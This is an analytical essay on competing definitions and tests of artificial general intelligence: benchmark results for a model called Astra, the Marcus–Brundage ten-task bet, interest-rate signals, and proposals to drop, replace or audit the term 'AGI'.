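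The games can therefore provide strong evidence against a claim of AGI but can't establish one. Systems that scored below 1 per cent couldn't learn something ordinary people could, but a score of 99.9 per cent rules out only that weakness. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Few people could pass those, so they would be a poor measure of whether a machine can learn what people can.

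### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed on a test with a clear threshold for success. AI must be able to do eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. They wrote in December 2024 that eight would be "strong evidence" for the "general" in AGI.

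By their own count, four of the ten tasks are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film well enough to laugh in the right places, understanding a new novel, writing a short biography without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game. Two need an expert, who would have to write persuasive legal briefs with no made-up cases and more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The last four, at the limit of what the best people can do, are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

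A machine that could do all six ordinary and expert tasks would still need at least two of the hardest four to pass. One reader commented under the post that the prizewinning tasks verge on superintelligence, and Forrester made much the same complaint in September 2026. Roytburg presents the list as a tangible version of what a well-educated adult can do, but hardly any well-educated adult can write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Probably no single person has ever been able to do eight of the ten.

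The objection rules out using the list as a definition of AGI. It is weaker against what Marcus and Brundage wrote, because strong evidence for something needn't be a requirement for it. Winning an Olympic marathon is strong evidence that someone is fit, but most fit people will never do it. If AI can do only seven of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will win the bet, but that won't show that AGI hasn't arrived.

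Judges whom both men accept will have wide discretion in deciding what is worthy of a Pulitzer and whether a system partly tailored to a task is still general enough. The rules limit each task to roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's effort. The judges could make the literary tasks easier to check by mixing the machine's book with that year's finalists and asking experienced prize jurors to rank them without knowing which one the machine wrote.

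### How Astra compares with older proposals

A week after the Astra launch, the AGI Society, which has a journal and conference on AGI, compared the model's results with a long list of proposed tests. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

Some of the older proposed tests require the machine to have a body. The coffee test, attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house. The robot student test requires it to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Astra is software, so testers would have to choose a robot before running the coffee test, and a failure might be caused by the robot rather than by Astra.

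Evidence is also missing for more ordinary reasons. The AGI Society relies on earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain by its design. It also notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some other abilities researchers have proposed. These gaps don't show that Astra would fail, but they mean a count of its successes would mostly reflect which tests people had run. OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra, but Astra ranked well below its predecessor when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the test, according to Live Science.

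The comparison also separates Astra from OpenAI's other systems, because a group of systems that can do every task between them doesn't necessarily include one that can do them all. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check. Astra's part is useful evidence for the last task on Marcus and Brundage's list, but the proposed solution is evidence about the other model.

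### Easy questions, answered every time

Most of these tests reward a system for the hardest thing it can do. An examiner could instead ask each easy question several times and count only those the system answers correctly every time.

The score would then depend on how the mistakes are spread. Suppose a model gets 3 per cent of answers wrong. If it always fails on the same few questions, asking everything five times will still give a score of 97 per cent. If the mistakes are scattered at random, it will get all five answers right on only

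$$0.97^5\approx0.86$$

of the questions. For someone who wants to leave a system unsupervised, scattered mistakes are worse than a short list of known weaknesses, because nobody can plan around them.

People also make careless mistakes, especially when they are asked the same question repeatedly. Evaluators would have to hold people to the same standard before judging whether a system has human-level reliability.

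### What interest rates measure

Basil Halperin's preferred signal, real interest rates, avoids exams altogether. Investors reveal these rates through the prices they pay for inflation-protected government bonds. The reasoning comes from a standard model of saving, in which

$$r=\rho+\gamma g.$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ measures how impatient people are, $g$ is the growth they expect, and $\gamma$ measures how much they dislike having a lot less in one year than in another. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. Halperin's rule of thumb, one point of interest for each point of growth, amounts to setting $\gamma$ at 1. If the true value is 2, each point of growth adds two points of interest.

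A market signal has an advantage over the other tests because no AI company can choose the harness. Investors also lose money if they are wrong. So far they don't seem to expect anything dramatic. According to Roytburg, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds tend to *drop* when a major model comes out, by over 0.1 percentage points on average. Halperin takes this as a sign of disappointment.

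But a small effect on growth is hard to see in interest rates. Halperin helped run a survey in which most groups, from the general public to AI researchers, expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. By his rule, that would raise real interest rates by half a point, much less than they have risen since 2021. The signal would be much clearer if investors believed the heads of AI companies who talk about 10 per cent growth.

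Rates can also give a misleading signal. Halperin acknowledges that fear of AI could send investors into government bonds, which would lower yields even if they expected AI to be extremely capable. In the saving model, people who think a catastrophe is likely have less reason to save, which raises rates even without any growth. Narrow systems that together automated half the economy would also raise rates, although none of them was general.

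### Choosing the test

Using a fixed test has already improved the argument about Astra, because people can correct claims about test results in a way they can't correct "AGI has arrived". Within days, anyone who had seen scores of both 62.7 and 99.9 per cent could find out that both were correct and which settings had produced each. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, and its own results showed that it was wrong.

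It is harder to check whether a test is good, because there is no undisputed AGI to try it on. But a test of human-like generality can be tried on people, and a good many of them should pass. Practically no one could do eight of Marcus and Brundage's tasks, and most people might fall below the median on at least one of DeepMind's ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues could learn a lot by giving their whole exam to 200 well-educated adults.

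Even a test that most adults pass may be the wrong one for a particular decision. An employer could compare tests to see which best predicts whether a system can do a job unsupervised, while a government could look for the one that best predicts dangerous abilities, and they might well choose different tests. Each would also have to choose a pass mark, as a country does for its driving test. Accident records can show which test best identifies dangerous drivers, but the country still has to decide how much danger to allow on the roads.

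## Proposals to drop, replace or regulate the term

People who design tests for AGI assume that it is worth measuring. Some researchers want to drop AGI as a goal, and others want to replace the term with one of their own. Another proposal is to keep the term but examine who defines it and what they stand to gain.

### Dropping AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues argued that researchers should stop using AGI as the goal that guides the whole field, though they don't want to ban the word. They think using AGI this way aggravates existing problems in AI research.

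One problem with the term is that it creates an illusion of consensus. Two laboratories that both say they are building AGI seem to agree, even if one wants a machine that does paid work and the other wants one that learns like a child. A vague goal also encourages bad science, since researchers who haven't defined AGI can present almost any result as a step towards it. They may treat a political choice as purely technical, or adopt a goal because it attracts money.

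Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn of "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions. A hospital that buys a "general" assistant may not decide whether the assistant can advise on drug doses until a nurse asks it to. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, such as handling many tasks, accepting many kinds of data and coping with data that was not used in training. Finally, few organisations can afford the computing power needed to work on AGI, and those few choose the goals for technology that will affect everyone, while users and experts in other fields have little say.

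Researchers chase benchmark scores and neglect to state their hypotheses even in areas of AI where nobody mentions AGI. Most of the paper's evidence concerns AI research in general, so it doesn't show that pursuing AGI makes these problems worse. Someone could test that by comparing 200 papers that name AGI as their aim with 200 similar ones that don't, and counting how many in each group said in advance what would count as failure. The illusion of consensus about what AGI means has probably weakened now that OpenAI's leaders call the term poorly defined.

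Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people help choose them. Warning nurses about sepsis four hours earlier, for example, would be a specific goal, and a hospital could check whether a system had met it.

They also consider keeping AGI as a goal but defining it better. They admit they can't rule out a definition that avoids these problems, but they doubt it would be enough. People like AGI partly because it offers the whole field a single goal, which conflicts with pursuing many. They also attach so many hopes and fears to the word that a careful definition may not stop the hype. Brockman's "AGI era" supports that last point, since it made headlines without a definition.

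If researchers still want one overall goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is even vaguer than AGI, because it leaves open which people should benefit and how. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would settle such questions through democratic debate, but people could debate the tasks and weights in a definition of AGI the same way.

### The politics inside a definition

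Three of the same researchers had already examined those choices in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, like health, meaning that people use the word both to describe something and to approve of it. Anyone who defines such a concept has to decide what is worth having, even if the definition looks technical.

By defining AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", the charter openly ranks that work above everything else people do. By that standard, a machine that could replace every paid nanny would count for more than one that was good company for the dying. Other choices are less obvious. *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although checking whether a robot has folded a shirt is no harder than grading an essay. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that AI had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, they implied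 that arithmetic and factual accuracy, which the models were bad at, were less important.

Most definitions also compare a machine with one person, though people solve many of their hardest problems in groups. Many definitions treat intelligence as skill at reaching a goal, whatever the goal is, so noticing that the instructions are foolish doesn't count as intelligence.

*Unsocial Intelligence* identifies the choices behind definitions of AGI and makes a convincing case that these definitions contain values. That isn't a reason to abandon the term. Doctors disagree about what health is, but they still measure blood pressure and decide separately which readings to treat. The paper doesn't regard values as a flaw. It recommends stating them openly and letting more people help choose them, and people can do both while still using the term "AGI".

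### Does the vagueness attract money?

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the term stays vague because vagueness helps its backers. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" lasts because it promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which makes the promise nearly impossible to check. Backers of a vaguely defined product can recover from failure by changing what they promise, which is harder with a narrowly defined product such as insulin.

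The paper describes nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about AGI itself: what it is, what it is for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that investors and politicians respond to these uncertainties by acting early. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in 2025 without an agreed definition of what it was trying to build, and talk of an AGI arms race helped justify Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project.

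Belsunces Gonçalves calls this a theoretical paper and bases it on selected statements and documents from leading figures in AGI. These sources show that company leaders made vague promises and that investors gave them money, but not that investors did so because the promises were vague. OpenAI also had ChatGPT to show investors, and Belsunces Gonçalves accepts that AGI gains credibility from AI that already works. A comparison of start-ups with similar products, only some of which promise AGI, would be better evidence.

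The paper says that an open letter calling for a pause in AI training came six days after a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, but it dates the letter to March 22, almost two months before the hearing. Not all the promises it cites are remote, since Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicts that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030". That prediction can be checked soon if he defines AGI.

### Replacing AGI with a new term

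Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. It doesn't have to be good at everything, and they expect a system that specialises in folding proteins to do that better than one that also has to do laundry.

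Goldfeder and colleagues reject "general" partly because they think humans aren't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can beat him easily. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

LeCun had made a similar argument in public in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis replied by distinguishing general from universal intelligence and argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

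That shows people aren't universal, but "general" usually means something weaker. A general hospital is still called general even though it doesn't treat animals. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, without assuming a single underlying capacity. A machine could meet this definition and still make mistakes that few humans would.

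### What "no free lunch" rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that true generality isn't feasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorems that Majumdar used against "learns anything". *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the theorems to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists. But the theorems treat every possible pattern as equally likely, and almost all possible patterns are noise. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of digits, is one way to see this. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ binary digits but fewer than $2^{n-20}$ programs that are more than 20 digits shorter than those strings, so fewer than one string in a million has such a program. By contrast, ordinary software can shorten a long English text by thousands of digits, because letters and words follow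 patterns.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. If so, the no free lunch theorems don't prevent a single learner from doing well on many of those problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with limited energy has less for each task when it has more tasks to learn. Shared structure between tasks weakens this argument, which would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common. Someone who knows Spanish, for example, needs less effort to learn Italian. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help, but point out that training on one task can also damage performance on another. They may well be right that the best protein-folding system will be a specialist, but general systems could still be needed, just as a hospital with the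 country's best heart surgeon still needs general practitioners.

### Does SAI escape the old troubles?

SAI has a clear advantage over many definitions of AGI because a system can't qualify just by memorising the answers. But Chollet's definition was already based on how efficiently a system learns, and SAI leaves open familiar questions, such as which humans the system must beat and how long it may take to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues also admit that they haven't defined the "utility" a task beyond human ability must have to count.

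They would still have to weight the tasks. Suppose system A needs 5 hours to learn to drive a van and 400 to learn bookkeeping, while system B needs 50 and 40. B learns faster on average if the two skills count equally (45 hours against 202.5), but A learns faster if driving has 95 per cent of the weight (about 25 hours against 50).

In November 2026, after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's model Claude, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

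Other people can check a figure of 20 hours, whereas Musk offered nothing they could check. But a teenager starts with 17 years' experience of moving around and watching traffic, and after 20 lessons still can't drive safely in every kind of weather. Chollet's definition accounts for what a learner already knows, which SAI's measure of speed omits. Musk was also judging a proof and LeCun a driving lesson, so a new name for the goal wouldn't have brought them closer to agreement.

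Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, suggest another replacement, "Artificial Multiple Intelligences". They assess a whole arrangement of models, tools, people and organisations, without requiring anyone to declare that a single model has passed a threshold. An arrangement qualifies more fully the better it can sustain long projects, transfer skills, operate safely, cover its costs and keep the public's trust. These criteria are sensible for someone buying an AI system, but they are an odd account of intelligence, because a rise in electricity prices could make a system count as less intelligent even if its abilities stayed the same.

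Fletcher and Khan also describe a replacement with a clear pass mark. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers "transformative AI", which arrives when AI agents can win half of all jobs, weighted by money, from employers who don't know they are hiring a machine. His definition specifies the work, the weights, the threshold and the judges, and it would be just as precise if he called it AGI.

### Auditing the people who define it

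Aguilera Briones expects rival definitions to persist and proposes a procedure for judging them. An assessor gives each definition a low, partial or high score on five criteria:

- **Test:** whether people could apply the definition and agree on the result.
- **Breadth:** whether it requires ability in many areas that nobody can choose afterwards.
- **Autonomy:** whether it says if the system must act by itself.
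- **Standard:** whether it says exactly what the system has to match.
- **Stability:** whether its meaning stays the same over time.

Aguilera Briones scored one example from each of five families of definition, and the "deflationary" position that no single definition is possible or desirable. The last column shows the result for the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks.

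| Family | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability | Is the claim certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undetermined |
| Capability levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Psychological profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
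| Learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Deflationary | Low | – | – | – | – | Declines to rule |

Only one of the five families could certify the claim, and it has the lowest scores. Aguilera Briones explains why the claim sounds stronger than it is, without concluding that it is false. Hendrycks and colleagues use "well-educated adult" as their standard and require a system to match that adult across the whole range of mental abilities. The claim uses their phrase but covers only the tasks that AI does well.

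Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, and says that others still need to try the procedure. They could start by scoring the five families independently. Two people picking from the three levels at random would agree on about eight of the 25 scores, so independent scorers would need to agree on many more than that to show that the procedure is reliable.

The result for learning efficiency is already out of date. It relied on the best entry in a 2025 competition, which scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and Astra has since scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. This also casts doubt on the "high" score that the table gives the definition for its test. Under Aguilera Briones's own rule, a definition gets only "partial" for its test if an important boundary is missing. ARC Prize says even a perfect score wouldn't prove a system is AGI, so its definition has an excellent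 test but no pass mark, and "partial" would be fairer.

The audit of who controls a definition is separate from the scores. It records that OpenAI wrote the charter's definition and can change it privately, that nobody is responsible for certifying a result, and that there is no appeal. OpenAI could benefit from either verdict, since announcing AGI may help it raise money and denying it may postpone regulation. The expert panel in OpenAI's 2025 contract with Microsoft added an outside check, but the public couldn't appeal the panel's decision.

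Having an interest in a definition doesn't make it wrong, and critics of the term have interests too. Goldfeder and colleagues say that SAI points towards self-supervised learning and world models, methods that LeCun has promoted for years. Aguilera Briones admits that the author's own research programme would benefit if governments adopted the framework.

That programme concerns countries that regulate AI using definitions written elsewhere. Nineteen Latin American countries, for example, produce about 6.6 per cent of world output but receive 1.12 per cent of investment in AI. Aguilera Briones thinks such countries should be able to examine an imported definition of AGI, decide for themselves whether a system meets it and refuse later changes, but doesn't expect each of them to invent its own. The framework is not a law, so a company can ignore the audit until a government or a large customer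 requires it.

### Keeping the word

The term AGI already appears in American law. The defence act for 2026 set up a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including AGI, but Lawfare notes that the act doesn't define AGI. The committee has to report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). The missing definition does little harm here, since military planners ought to consider several kinds of machine, but it would do a lot of harm if Congress later used the term to decide which systems need a licence. The committee could reduce that risk by including a definition in its report.

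Forecasters need the term less. The AI Impacts surveys ask about "every task" and "every occupation" instead. Forecasters who do use "AGI" can define it. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes AGI as a family of related concepts and uses the term mainly to mean human-level general capability.

One reason to keep the term is that OpenAI made promises about AGI in its charter, and it would be harder to hold the company to them if everyone abandoned the word.

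The term AGI can also still name a shared direction, as Irving's road-trip comparison suggests. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick defined the term in a single sentence before giving his verdict of "almost", so readers who prefer a stricter definition can disagree with him without misunderstanding him. But the next person to say "AGI" may mean something else, and headlines rarely have room for a definition.

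### The next announcement

If a company announced that its new model was AGI and cited only a score of 94 per cent on a test of office work as evidence, each proposal would change the argument over that claim in a different way.

| Response | What people would do | What they could still argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the goal | Ignore the label and ask which jobs the model can do | Whether those jobs are worth automating |
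| Replace it with SAI | Time the model as it learns work that is new to it | Which work counts, and what the model already knew |
| Audit the definition | Find out who chose the test and the pass mark, and who gains | Which definition to use |
| Keep the word and define it | Check the model against the company's stated definition | Whether that definition deserves the name |

Researchers who dropped AGI as a goal might produce the most useful information about a model, but they couldn't stop the company that built it from announcing that it was AGI. Measuring how quickly the model learned might show that it had practised for the test and couldn't do anything else. An audit would be most useful if the company had written the test itself or had lowered the pass mark just before the announcement. Of these proposals, only a stated definition of AGI would let people call the announcement false.

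These responses are compatible. A researcher can work on earlier warnings of sepsis while a lawyer writes a definition of AGI into a contract and someone else checks who profits from the term. But a company has little reason to define AGI voluntarily, because a precise claim is easier to disprove. Customers have more influence than critics because they can refuse to pay extra for "AGI" until the seller puts its definition in the contract and agrees to refund them if the model doesn't meet it.
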